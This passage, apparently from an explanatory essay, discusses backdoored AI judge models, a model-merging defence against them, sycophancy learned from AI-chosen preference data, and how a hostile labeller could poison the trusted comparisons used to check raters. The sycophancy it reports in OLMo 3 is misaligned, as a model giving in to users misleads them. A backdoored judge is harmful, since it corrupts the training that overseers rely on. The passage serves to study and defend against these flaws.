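Tong and colleagues defended against the attack with model merging, which averages the parameters of separately trained models and takes little computation. They merged a judge that scored single answers with one that compared pairs, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero even though both judges had the backdoor. The merged judge remained accurate on ordinary answers. The result is promising, but an attacker who knows that developers will merge the judges might design a backdoor that survives it.

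Replacing human raters doesn't guarantee neutral data either. In the OLMo 3 comparisons, models wrote the answers, and a fixed rule or another model chose the preferred one. The trained model still learned to give in to users.

Developers still need people to decide what good behaviour is where no automatic check exists, and to notice problems that no test covers, as OpenAI's expert testers nearly did. They also need people to label the trusted comparisons used to check raters and AI judges. This can be a much smaller job than rating a whole dataset, since Min and colleagues needed only about 50 trusted comparisons, but each label then matters more. One hostile person who labelled all 50 could make honest raters look suspicious and hide the dishonest ones. Having five people label all 50 would take only 250 judgements, while few companies could afford to have five people label each of a million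 comparisons.
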